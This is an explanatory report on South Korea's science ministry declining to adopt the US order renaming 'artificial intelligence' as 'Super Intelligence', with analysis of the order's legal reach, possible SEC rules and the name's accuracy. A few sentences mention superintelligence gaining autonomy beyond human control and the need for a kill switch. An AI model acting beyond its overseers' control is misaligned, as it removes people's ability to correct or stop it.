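# South Korea's decision not to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence"

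## What did South Korea's science ministry say, and when?

On Tuesday 6 October 2026, an official at South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT said the ministry had not considered replacing the term "artificial intelligence" (AI) with "super intelligence" (SI). A week earlier, President Donald Trump had ordered US executive agencies to make that replacement in their own documents. *Korea has no plans to follow US push to replace term AI*, published in The Korea Times, an English-language newspaper in Seoul, quotes the unnamed official: "There has been no consideration at our level of using such terminology."

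Super Intelligence, capitalized, is the Trump administration's new name for artificial intelligence and covers the same technology. The lowercase, one-word "superintelligence" is a research concept. *"AI라고 말하는 사람은 적"이라는 트럼프, 사태가 심각하다*, an essay on the Korean news site OhmyNews, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The two terms are easy to confuse in English and even easier to confuse in Korean, which has no capital letters. The essay uses the same word (초지능, *chojineung*) for both, so it has to put quotation marks around the word whenever it means Trump's term.

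### The ministry, the minister and the hearing

The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communication technology) leads South Korea's AI policy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists it in a catalogue of national AI policies as the body responsible for the country's AI strategy. Bae Kyung-hoon became minister in July 2025 and promised a "leap" into the world's top three AI nations in the inaugural address, according to Financial News.

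The government later raised the post's rank, making Bae a deputy prime minister as well and giving him a coordinating role. At a press conference before the promotion took effect, reported in Asia Business Daily's *Press Conference Marks 50 Days Ahead of Ministry's Upgrade*, Bae said that Korea had no forum where all ministries could discuss science, technology and AI together, and that ministries running their own AI projects could end up duplicating each other's work. A new ministerial meeting was meant to fix this. The budgets involved were 35.3 trillion won for research and 10.1 trillion won for AI. The science ministry is the obvious one to ask what the Korean state calls AI, though it does not speak for the presidential office or the foreign ministry.

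The question came up because of the National Assembly's annual audit, in which committees of Korea's parliament question the ministries about their work. The committee for science, ICT, broadcasting and communications questioned the science ministry on 6 October. Lee Kyung-tae (이경태), who covered the day for the Korean news agency Newspim, summarised Bae's opening remarks, and the summary does not mention SI. Bae set out three aims: a stronger position in AI, a healthier base for science and technology, and support for young talent and the regions. The first aim again included the top-three ambition, along with private investment in AI data centres and AI chips, AI education for the whole population, and a service called "AI for Everyone" that the government wants to launch by the end of the year.

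During the audit, Park Jeong-ha, a legislator from the conservative People Power Party, asked who had decided to put 4.7 trillion won (roughly $3.5 billion) of state money into a new project to build a frontier AI model, meaning one comparable to the most capable in the world. Park said the project seemed to have come from nowhere. Part of Bae's answer, in Lee's account, was that the US government's announcement of superintelligence had changed the goal. Shortly before the audit, the ministry had tried to clear up confusion by announcing that it would keep its existing competition for home-built models and run the frontier programme alongside it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*.

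The Korea Times describes this as Bae using "the term SI", which may be slightly inaccurate. Lee writes 초지능, the ordinary Korean word for superintelligence, followed by the English word spelled out in Korean letters. This wording appears in Lee's summary of the answer, not in a direct quotation. The two reports do not establish which expression Bae used.

The difference matters a little because Bae was using the Korean word long before Trump took up the English one. In May 2026 Asia Business Daily's *Baek Kong-hoon* (the headline misspells the minister's name) quoted Bae on the need to plan for superintelligence as a stage beyond artificial general intelligence, the usual term for AI that matches human abilities in all areas. At the 6 October hearing, Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party also raised the idea, saying that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had warned of the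 danger if superintelligence gained autonomy beyond human control. Lee (2026), in *배경훈, 아모데이 AI 위험 경고에 "이율배반적"*, reports that Bae called Amodei's position self-contradictory but agreed that AI needs a kill switch. Kim was plainly using the research concept, but Bae was talking about an American announcement, so a listener could reasonably have wondered whether he had adopted the American name too. The official's remark to the newspaper later that day cleared this up.

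### The order of events

- **22 September.** Trump tells the United Nations General Assembly that all US documents will switch to "super intelligence". The passage, as RedState's *Trump* (2026) transcribes it, adds "and hopefully the world's".
- **29 September.** Trump signs the order, which The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) carries on its website that afternoon, when it is already 30 September in Seoul.
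- **6 October.** Bae answers questions at the audit. The ministry official talks to The Korea Times.
- **8 October, 11:41 in Seoul.** The newspaper publishes the official's words. In Washington it is still the evening of 7 October.
- **8 October in Washington.** Trump posts on Truth Social that the White House will regard people who go on saying "artificial intelligence" as "THE ENEMY".

The last two entries share a date, which has caused confusion about their order. Seoul is thirteen hours ahead of Washington in October. Trump posted on Thursday, Washington time, so his post cannot have appeared before 13:00 on Thursday in Seoul, when the Korean article had already been online for more than an hour. The Korea Times' wire story on the post, *Trump says anyone who does not call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026), followed early on Friday, Korean time. The official had spoken about two days before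 any of these were published, so the ministry was not replying to the threat of being an enemy of the White House.

The timing also limits how much can be read into "no consideration." The official spoke less than a week after the order was signed, and that period included a weekend. The ministry was preparing for its yearly audit, so it would have been more surprising if it had studied a vocabulary change that another country had just imposed on its own civil servants.

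### One official and one newspaper

Everything known about the ministry's position on the name comes from one article quoting an unnamed official. That is thin evidence, but probably enough for such a modest claim. An official has little reason to say falsely that there is no plan, and the remark is consistent with the minister's opening statement to the committee that day, in which Bae called the technology "AI".

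"At our level" could refer to the ministry or to the official's own part of it, but neither reading includes the rest of the government. The official presumably spoke Korean, and the article prints only English, so readers can't check the phrase against the original. The newspaper's own wording is broader. It paraphrases the official as saying that "the government" has no plans to replace AI with SI. It opens by describing the ministry as "distancing itself" from the American push, and ends by reporting that the ministry is concentrating on Korea's own technology and regards the American change of name as having "little practical benefit".

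That last phrase is the only reason anyone has reported for Korea's position. It appears without quotation marks in the article's closing paragraph, where the newspaper interprets the ministry's stance. It is unclear from the article whether the reporter condensed something the official said or inferred the reason from the ministry's priorities.

Taiwan's UDN gave Chinese-language readers a firmer version in *川普要AI改稱SI 南韓拒絕*, whose headline says that South Korea refuses. The article quotes officials as telling The Korea Times that the change has 「毫無實質效益」, "no real benefit whatsoever". This turns a paraphrase into a quotation and changes "little" benefit to none. The article also says the officials stressed that Korea will keep the term "AI", a commitment that the quoted official did not make. It dates the ministry's statement to 8 October, the day the Korean article came out, and places Trump's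 "enemy" post of the same day directly after it.

*南韓拒跟進把AI改SI 是要和川普為敵？*, in the sister paper World Journal, repeats the supposed quotation and much of the text around it, so it is not independent confirmation. Its headline includes the question of whether Korea means to make an enemy of Trump. According to a summary above the article, labelled as AI-generated, Korea rejected Trump's "demand" (要求) that it change the name.

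Both Chinese-language reports also give strained relations with Washington as a motive for Korea's position. They cite Trump's announcement that Korea would invest up to $54 billion in a liquefied natural gas project in Alaska, the Korean industry ministry's reply that it would not invest unless the project made commercial sense, and Trump's threat of higher tariffs. The dispute may well be real and serious, but the Korea Times article does not link it to the name, and the official's one quoted sentence does not mention it. A ministry that had not thought about the matter would have said the same thing even if relations had been good.

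### "Has not considered" and "refuses"

The official's statement, "We have not considered it", describes the ministry's thinking as of 6 October. It is not a refusal, because it doesn't imply that anyone had proposed the change to the ministry or told it to make the change, and the ministry could still consider it later. The newspaper's phrase, "no plans", goes further because it describes an intention, but governments readily drop that phrase when their plans change.

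Washington had not publicly asked South Korea to change the term. Trump addressed his hope for "the world's" documents to the whole General Assembly and named no country. On the day of the speech, Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary of state, emailed staff at the State Department bureau that deals with international organisations and told them to change every reference to the technology. The Associated Press story in Boston 25 News' *US diplomats told to say 'super intelligence' — not 'artificial intelligence'* makes clear that these instructions were to American diplomats about their own remarks and papers. The order of 29 September, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints in full, binds US agencies and contains no provision on foreign governments.

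American officials started pressing other countries to adopt the new term after the Korean official spoke. Nine days later, on 15 October, Erin Browne, the US Treasury's undersecretary for international affairs, told Reuters that Washington wanted the term to take hold internationally and was negotiating over its use in a statement by the International Monetary Fund's steering committee. CNA's story, *US Treasury pushes global partners to rename AI as 'super intelligence'*, mentions no approach to Seoul. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that a cable on 20 October extended the wording to all of the department's communications, a rule for American officials rather than foreign governments.

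According to the public record, the ministry was clarifying its own minister's remark for a newspaper. The claim "South Korea rejects Trump's demand" is unsupported because nobody has produced evidence of a demand, though diplomats could have raised the matter privately without the press learning of it.

### After 6 October

The "enemy" post gave the ministry a natural occasion to repeat or soften its position, but no later ministry statement about the name had surfaced by early December 2026. One may still exist, because Korean ministries answer reporters' questions every working day and a one-line reply in Korean may not be widely reported.

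Bae's later statements suggest no change. On 23 October, two weeks after Trump's post, the minister returned to the same committee for the closing session of the audit and again defended the 4.7 trillion won. Lee (2026), in *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다"*, reports that Bae denied acting on the president's instructions and said the project's corporate structure was still undecided. Bae also argued that Korea needed the project partly to respond to the superintelligence that the United States and China were discussing. The project and the models it is meant to produce were still called "frontier AI".

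Trump's campaign has meanwhile shifted its focus to companies. At the end of November, he wrote that Paul Atkins, who chairs the US Securities and Exchange Commission, would soon make the term mandatory. Segye Ilbo's *'AI 대신 SI' 강요하는 트럼프… 뭐가 다르길래* explained the dispute to Korean readers on 30 November without mentioning the Korean government. It covered the commission's powers over company filings and the executives, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who had begun to say SI on earnings calls.

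## What does the US order require, and whom does it bind?

Executive order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", is an instruction from the US president that binds the executive branch, meaning the departments and agencies that carry out federal law. A president can't use an executive order to rewrite a statute, or to put duties on people outside government unless a statute already gives the president that power. The order cites no such statute. It has four short sections, and the first is the one that gets quoted, though it is the least important legally.

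### The four sections

Section 1, on the order's purpose, argues that the government should update its vocabulary because today's systems have gone far beyond what American scientists had in mind when they named the field seventy years ago. The section ends with a statement of policy. In the text that Hindustan Times printed, the executive branch is to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of the older terms and "will not acknowledge the usage" of those terms "in any applicable setting". The order doesn't explain what it means not to acknowledge a word, and agencies have since read the phrase in different ways.

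Section 2 requires agencies to use the new terms in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and "other non-statutory documents". The duty applies "to the maximum extent permitted by law", so an agency must still write "artificial intelligence" where a statute requires it. Agencies don't have to change existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or other historical documents. A contract from 2025 can therefore keep the term "AI", but one drafted in November 2026 would probably need the new terms because it counts as a non-statutory document.

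Section 3 defines SI and sets a drafting task with a deadline. Section 4 is mostly the standard language that closes American executive orders. One of its clauses provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, its officials "or any other person", so a citizen who receives a letter about "AI" from the Department of Labor can't sue over it.

The order also sets no penalty, as Lee Sang-min (이상민), a Washington correspondent for Newspim, pointed out in a report on Trump's "enemy" post. Compliance depends on the ordinary chain of command, so a sailor who ignores the rule answers to a superior officer. According to *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications*, the director of the Navy staff told senior commanders to review their public releases, internal websites and presentations within 30 days and report back when they had finished.

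### The definition, and a spam filter

For now, SI means the same thing as "artificial intelligence" in existing federal law. Section 3 uses the definition in title 15 of the United States Code, section 9401(3), part of a 2020 law that set up a national AI research programme. That law defines AI as any machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by humans by making "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under the definition, such systems take in information from machines and people, turn it into models by automated analysis, and use the models to work out options for information or action.

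This definition is very broad and includes no threshold of ability. For example, a federal agency's email spam filter counts as AI if it has learned from past messages, and since 29 September it has also counted as Super Intelligence. People set the filter's objective, which is to keep junk out of inboxes. The filter predicts how likely each message is to be junk and decides which folder to put it in, and the folder is part of a virtual environment.

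Suppose the agency publishes a yearly report on its computer systems:

- The 2025 report, which describes "an AI-based spam filter", stays as it is.
- The 2026 report, written after the order, has to describe "an SI-based spam filter".
- The contract under which the agency bought the filter in 2024 still says "artificial intelligence".
- If a statute requires the agency to list its uses of "artificial intelligence", the filter belongs on that list, as it did before.

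The filter catches the same amount of junk in both years. Any legal duties it had as AI still apply, and it has no new ones. A filter that only checks senders against a fixed list of blocked addresses arguably wasn't AI before, so it arguably isn't SI now.

The report's author might be able to avoid choosing between the two names. *"We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself"*, a Space.com article based on internal NASA documents, found that NASA still permits specific technical terms such as "machine learning", "large language models" and "chatbot". A NASA employee could therefore write "machine-learning spam filter" without using either name, but would have to change "generative AI" to "generative SI".

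The purpose clause in section 1 of the order describes frontier systems that open up new forms of creativity, but the definition in section 3 also covers office software that has existed for decades. Even for frontier systems, the term "super intelligence" is disputed. The mismatch between the two sections does no legal harm, because the order borrows the whole definition and changes only the label. It would start to matter if someone wrote a new definition, which the rest of section 3 calls for.

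### The 60-day task

The order gave Michael Kratsios, the assistant to the president for science and technology, 60 days to submit draft legislation containing a federal definition of SI. The definition has to reflect "the capabilities described in section 1". Kratsios also has to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the current definition of AI, list the other statutes that would need matching amendments, and recommend any further action by the president or the agencies.

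The order's 60-day deadline, counted from 29 September, fell on 28 November 2026. By early December, no report had surfaced that Kratsios had delivered the draft. This is weak evidence that he missed the deadline, because the proposal goes to the president and the order doesn't require anyone to publish it, so the White House may already have it.

Delivery would change little by itself. Only Congress can enact a statutory definition, and the president's opponents won both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It describes lawmakers eager to investigate the AI industry and its ties to the White House. They seem unlikely to spend time writing the president's preferred name into law.

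A definition of SI based on the capabilities in section 1 would presumably leave out spam filters. SI would then cover only part of what the law now calls AI, and agencies ordered not to say "AI" would need a third term for the rest. The order avoids this for now by keeping the old definition in force until a later presidential action or an act of Congress replaces it.

### How agencies have carried it out

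Agencies moved at different speeds. The National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced they were working to update their communications. The National Institutes of Health warned readers they might see both terms during the transition. The Food and Drug Administration began using SI in public communications on 16 November, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*, and said the order put no new obligations on those who submit information to the agency. A Korean drug maker applying for American approval can therefore keep writing "AI" in its application.

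The Pentagon went further and renamed an institution. On 13 November it announced that its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would become the Department of War Super Intelligence Office, with a new web domain and logo, as Sputnik's *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported from the press release. (Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but here it is mostly quoting.)

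NASA's four-phase schedule runs into December and includes at least one technical update that its planners expect to break existing software connections. The rule extends to contractors and to staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which a university runs for NASA. NASA took the "not acknowledge" phrase literally, so employees may not write "SI, formerly known as AI", even temporarily. Some complained in a recorded meeting that this would confuse the public, since the two terms already meant different things. One employee told Space.com that colleagues had begun calling it "the technology that must not be named". The National Institutes of Health evidently read the phrase more loosely, because its notice to readers names artificial intelligence and explains the change.

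Accounts of the campaign are most often wrong about the State Department. Michael Drager's email of 22 September went to only one bureau, and the Associated Press reporters who obtained it couldn't establish whether others had received anything similar. Claims that the whole department was under orders were therefore wrong in September. They became roughly right with the cable of 20 October, which DiMolfetta and Heckman say covers emails, speeches, websites and official titles. Like the order, the cable exempts legal language and historical records.

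The White House itself has used the new term inconsistently. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order appeared on a web page whose menu still listed "Lead the World in AI" among the president's priorities and linked to "AI.Gov". On 8 October, the day Trump declared users of the old term to be the enemy, the AI.gov site displayed "SI.gov" in large letters. Its address was still AI.gov, and anyone who typed in SI.gov got an error page. Lee Sang-min relayed that detail from the American news site Axios. Some of this inconsistency is ordinary delay, since a web address takes longer to change than a headline.

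By December most federal agencies had switched to "super intelligence", according to 72news.ru's *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic. The energy, labor and homeland security departments had rewritten their websites, though traces of the old name remained. Trump had also slipped and said "AI" in an October interview.

### The campaign around the order

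Trump disliked the word "artificial" before the order. At an AI summit in July 2025, he interrupted his speech to complain about it, asked someone in the audience to fix it, and suggested "genius" as a better description. The Daily Beast's *Now Trump Wants to Rename Artificial Intelligence to This* reported that the room laughed and that Trump insisted he meant it. The article also mentions the earlier renaming of the Gulf of Mexico as the Gulf of America, which likewise applied to federal agencies.

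On 19 September 2026, three days before his UN speech, Trump asked his followers on Truth Social to choose a replacement name from Superior Intelligence, Extreme Intelligence and Supreme Intelligence. He chose none of them. At the General Assembly, he said that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" and that the new name "sounds much better".

The speech changed no law in the United States or elsewhere, and Kratsios's remarks the next day make it harder to read Trump's hope for "the world's" documents as a demand. Speaking to the UN Security Council, Kratsios rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over the technology. He told the other governments that Americans' representatives would legislate for Americans and said, "You should do the same for your people." MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*, which quotes him, spells the new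 name as one word, so a reader could easily think Kratsios was discussing the research concept.

The order is partly a response to public opinion. Hindustan Times linked it to an American backlash over electricity prices and jobs, citing a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Section 1 of the order doesn't mention the polls. The official reason is accuracy. According to the fact sheet, as quoted by MeriTalk, the name "conveys the true capabilities" of the technology.

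Trump's statements after the order grew harsher but added no legal requirements. His post of 8 October called anyone who uses the old term an "enemy". Read literally, that would include the Korean ministry, most of the world's newspapers and the White House, whose website menu uses the term. The Korea Times, carrying a report by the French news agency AFP, noted that Trump didn't say what the consequences would be. A social media post isn't an executive order, and this one has no identifiable legal effect unless an official acts on it.

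In a post on 27 October, Trump criticised The Wall Street Journal for still writing "artificial intelligence" and vowed that the administration would soon officially ban the term in all relevant documents and everywhere else. Kim Min-jeong (김민정) of Newspim noted that a president has limited power to impose vocabulary on the press or private parties, and that the White House had used "artificial intelligence" in the title of an executive order in January. For federal documents, the vow mostly repeated what the September order already required. Trump named no legal instrument for banning the term "everywhere else", and it isn't clear what one would look like. A month later, news reports on the campaign still cited the September order as its legal basis.

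### What the Securities and Exchange Commission could do

On 28 November Trump claimed that Paul Atkins would soon make the new term mandatory, but didn't say who would have to use it. This claim is different because it involves an agency that does have power over private companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American financial markets and decides what companies must disclose to investors. By the next day the SEC had announced no formal change, according to IBTimes UK, which cited The Washington Post.

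The September order probably doesn't settle what the SEC must do, even in its own documents. It covers "executive departments and agencies" without saying whether these include regulators that Congress made independent of the president. Maalaimalar's *ஏஐ-க்கு விடைகொடுத்து எஸ்ஐ-க்கு வரவேற்பா?*, a Tamil-language newspaper report, takes the view that they don't. The commission has followed the order anyway, using the new terminology for a public roundtable on 9 November, where Atkins gave the closing remarks.

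Getting companies to comply is harder. *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, 2026) describes options that differ widely in how much they could compel companies to do.

The softest option is guidance, in which SEC staff publish their views on how companies should describe the technology. Staff also review company filings and can write to a company to ask why it used "AI". None of this makes the old term illegal, but some companies would change the word to avoid the letter, because they would have to answer it and that takes money and lawyers' time.

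The commission also has statutory authority to define terms, and could tell companies that using a similar term would mislead investors. This looks like the most promising route for Atkins, but it requires showing that the term "artificial intelligence" gives investors a false belief. That would be difficult, because investors have been reading the term for years and the government's own definition treats the two names as equivalent. "Super intelligence" seems more likely to mislead someone, for example if a company starts using it to describe a spam filter.

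A binding requirement would most likely need formal rulemaking. The commission would have to publish a proposed rule, take public comments, and weigh companies' switching costs against the benefits. It would then probably face a lawsuit under the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects free speech and limits the government's power to make people say things.

The SEC faces an unfavourable precedent. In 2015, according to 72news.ru, an appeals court ruled that it could not force companies to use particular wording. The description fits a case about minerals from war zones in central Africa, in which the court struck down a requirement that some companies declare that their products had "not been found" to be free of such minerals. The companies objected to labelling their own goods in the government's words, and a company required to call its product super intelligence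 could make a similar objection. The same summary says William Birdthistle, a former head of the SEC division that oversees investment funds, doubts that companies would comply even if the SEC used all its tools.

Charles Gasparino of Fox Business also raised the free-speech problem, but suggested that the SEC might be able to require the term in listed companies' disclosures, where the government already dictates much of the content. That is the best case for a mandate, but such a mandate would cover only what companies file. Bream could still say "AI" on television, as she did the following day.

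### Korean companies that file in the United States

Some Korean businesses file with the SEC, so a mandate could apply to them. Nobody in the administration has said whether it would, and no rule has been proposed. The SEC's existing rules give some idea of how a mandate might work.

Coupang, the online retailer that does most of its business in Korea, is legally an American company and files the same forms as other American companies, so any rule for domestic companies would cover it. SK Telecom and KT, two Korean telephone operators whose shares trade in New York, have long filed as foreign companies, using an annual report called Form 20-F. The SEC sometimes extends new disclosure requirements to that form, as it did with its cybersecurity rules in 2023. It sometimes exempts foreign companies instead, as it does from American-style quarterly reports. The requirement would therefore bind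 SK Telecom and KT only if the SEC added it to Form 20-F.

SEC staff could apply softer pressure sooner. They review the annual reports of both foreign and domestic companies, and could ask about the word "AI" in them without a new rule.

Any SEC action would apply to documents for American investors, which these companies write in English. It would not affect what they file with Korean regulators, what they call their products in Korea, or what they write when they apply to the ministry for money. A Korean telephone company might use "SI" in its US annual report and 인공지능, the usual Korean term for AI, in its Korean one. That would be untidy, but companies that report in two countries already use two sets of accounting terms.

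### Whether any of it can bind a foreign government

None of the US measures so far can bind foreign governments. The order and the State Department's instructions are for American officials, and the speech and the posts have no legal force, even over Americans. Trump has said that China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to use the term. If he did, that was an agreement between leaders and not a result of the order.

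In principle, the SEC could try to extend its planned wording rule to documents that describe South Korea. Governments that sell bonds to the American public file disclosure documents with the commission, as do some state-owned lenders. The Korea Development Bank is one of them, and its filings include a long description of the country and its economy. There is no sign that anyone has considered extending the rule this way, and it would be a condition of borrowing from American investors, which Korea can decline to do. It wouldn't change the name the Korean state uses in its own laws and ministries.

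Contracts could work in a similar way, since a contractor also agrees to the conditions. NASA already applies its wording rule to contractors, so a Korean institute that took on work for NASA might find the new term in its instructions.

The clause about not acknowledging "AI" is the only part of the order that might conceivably affect how the US government treats a foreign government's paperwork. A US agency could cite it to object to a South Korean government letter that mentions artificial intelligence. No such case has come to light, and the Food and Drug Administration's assurance to outsiders suggests that such objections are unlikely. Under the order's text, the Korean ministry can still use "AI" when replying to a US official who writes about "SI."

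## Is "super intelligence" an accurate name for today's AI?

The White House's official reason for the new name is accuracy, so people can check the name against what the systems do. Whether it is accurate depends on which systems it covers. "Super intelligence" is plainly wrong as a label for everything that US law calls artificial intelligence, which includes spam filters. It also exaggerates what the best systems of late 2026 can do, though much less than it would have a year earlier.

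### What researchers mean by the word

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaking colleague of Alan Turing, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

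Nick Bostrom gave the concept its modern name in the late 1990s and specified that "practically every field" includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it slightly more loosely, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Both definitions require a machine to be far better than people at nearly everything. Bostrom doesn't count a chess program because it is far better than people only at chess.

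Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is as broad as superintelligence but requires only roughly human-level ability. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, puts both on one scale. It calls a general system "competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of mental tasks, and a superintelligence if it outperforms every human. The paper rates narrow systems separately, and among these it classes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman.

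Researchers often call the same concept "artificial superintelligence", or ASI, which is easy to confuse with SI. ASCII.jp, a Japanese technology site, warned its readers that SI isn't short for ASI.

### The case against "artificial"

Trump's argument is mostly about how the old name sounds. On 19 September he wrote that many people found it "inaccurate, and very ineloquent", according to Hindustan Times' *'Superior' or 'Extreme Intelligence'?* A day later he dropped "Supreme Intelligence" from his online vote because it was losing badly, and he blamed its association with the Supreme Court. After signing the order, he called "artificial" "a fake word" and said it made the technology sound like a hoax, according to Lawler's *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Axios, 2026).

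He has a point about the word. "Artificial" can mean "made by people", as in artificial light, or "not the real thing", as in artificial flowers. The field's founders meant the first sense, and some of them disliked the name because it suggested the second. Herbert Simon, one of the founders, preferred "complex information processing", but conceded in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) that "it may prove easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it". Simon was probably right, since few people who hear "AI" today think of something fake. The complaint is also only a reason to drop "artificial", and "machine intelligence" would do that without implying anything about how clever the machines are.

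The order's first section makes a more substantial argument, that today's systems have outgrown what the field's founders had in mind. According to the text that Hindustan Times printed, this is because they do more than "imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and let people achieve what was previously impossible.

The term "artificial intelligence" was probably not coined for something much more modest than today's systems. It comes from a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy and three colleagues for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They hoped to make machines use language, form concepts, "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans, and improve themselves", and they thought ten scientists could make significant progress in one summer. Today's systems go far beyond anything those scientists built, but not so far beyond what they had in mind.

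The term "artificial intelligence" also describes a kind of technology without specifying how capable it is, so it would remain accurate even if the technology improved enormously. If "super intelligence" is more accurate, the reason must be the word "super".

### What the best systems can and can't do

The best evidence for "super" comes from mathematics. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, was proved with AI. The same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, which much of modern computing depends on. It shows that the number of steps needed to multiply two very large n-by-n grids of numbers grows as n to the power 2.25. Over several decades, human researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. Many expected it to be 2, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication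 Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), so the proof improved on the experts' method and showed that this expectation was wrong.

Then on 2 December Anthropic posted five pages, signed by its model Claude, that settle the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns certain transformations of an infinite-dimensional space, and asks whether each of them must send some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude's answer is no, and the paper constructs a transformation that doesn't. The Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras gave an account of it that month in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

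Some of the best living mathematicians had tried to solve these problems and failed. AI has therefore done things that the best human minds had not managed in at least one field, mathematics, where Bostrom's "scientific creativity" matters a great deal. These results are hard to explain as imitation alone, because there were no known human solutions to imitate.

The other condition is breadth, where the evidence is less favorable to the new name. *Humanity's First Exam*, published by Kelly and colleagues at Google in November 2026, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer correctly every time across repeated attempts and close variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less there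 than it did with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do, which hides its worst performance.

The test uses questions that some model had already got wrong, so it concentrates on weak spots, and the 86% figure doesn't measure the models' reliability at everyday work. The failures are also mostly of one kind. A defender of the White House could say that a mathematician with poor eyesight is still a great mathematician, and that "practically every field" allows for an exception.

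That defence fails under Good's definition, which requires the machine to surpass people at everything. It does better under Bostrom's. But about a quarter of the errors had nothing to do with vision, and it is odd for a mind supposedly far above the best human ones to fail a close variant of an easy question. There is also little evidence either way about general wisdom or social skills. Those areas have no famous problem like the Riemann hypothesis, whose solution everyone would recognise, so the evidence might stay poor even if AI gained these abilities.

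The OhmyNews columnist makes a similar point with older material, quoting the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes general-purpose AI as "jagged", meaning excellent at some tasks and poor at others. That description still fits, but AI is now much better at the tasks it does well. The columnist also quotes an expert who expected superintelligence "probably not in my lifetime", a prediction that looks much less safe after this autumn.

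"Super" is a fair word for some of what the best models do, but it's too strong for the models as a whole. Section 1 of the order comes close to this view, since it states only that the systems "increasingly represent" a new era, which is defensible as a claim about direction. But the order also covers spam filters, which lack abilities such as proving theorems.

### Does the old name cause the distrust?

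The order's unofficial motive is to counter public distrust of AI. According to Lawler, leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley fear that the backlash against AI and data centres will slow the industry, and the new label is part of an effort to change how the public sees it. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has started calling data centres "super intelligence factories".

The distrust is real, but the most quoted figure, the 71% for stricter limits, is the share who preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). Tim Malloy, a Quinnipiac analyst, paraphrased the question in WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) as whether people would sooner vote for someone "into the guardrails" who would slow things down a bit or someone "more go, go, go". Most people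 in both parties opposed a local data centre, including 55% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats.

Quinnipiac conducted that poll between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of plus or minus 3.8 points, according to the Taiwanese news site NOWnews. A simple random sample of about 670 people would have that margin, but pollsters who weight their results need more interviews to reach it. In the poll, 25% approved of how Trump was handling AI and 58% disapproved.

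Two other polls from the following days point the same way:

- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same survey 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, as the Egyptian site El Balad reported in El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. On speed, 47% wanted to slow development of powerful systems and 30% wanted to pause it until someone could assess their safety. Only 14% were content with the current pace.
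- The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked US adults whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. In Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

These answers don't fit Trump's diagnosis, because someone who suspected that the technology was fake would have no reason to fear it might end the human race. Lawler likewise observes that most Americans agree with Trump that AI isn't a hoax, and that this is why they are worried.

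The timing is also a problem for the theory. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it got worse, and that seven in ten expected it to cut jobs. The name had been the same for seventy years, so it can't by itself explain why opinion worsened recently, though it could still have a small negative effect.

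Pollsters could test fairly cheaply whether a new name would help. They would split a sample at random, ask half the people about "artificial intelligence" and the other half about "super intelligence", and compare the answers. Such experiments sometimes find an effect. In 2011 Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues reported that 44% of Republicans believed in "global warming" and 60% in "climate change", while Democrats gave much the same answer for both. No published survey of this kind about "super intelligence" had surfaced by early December 2026.

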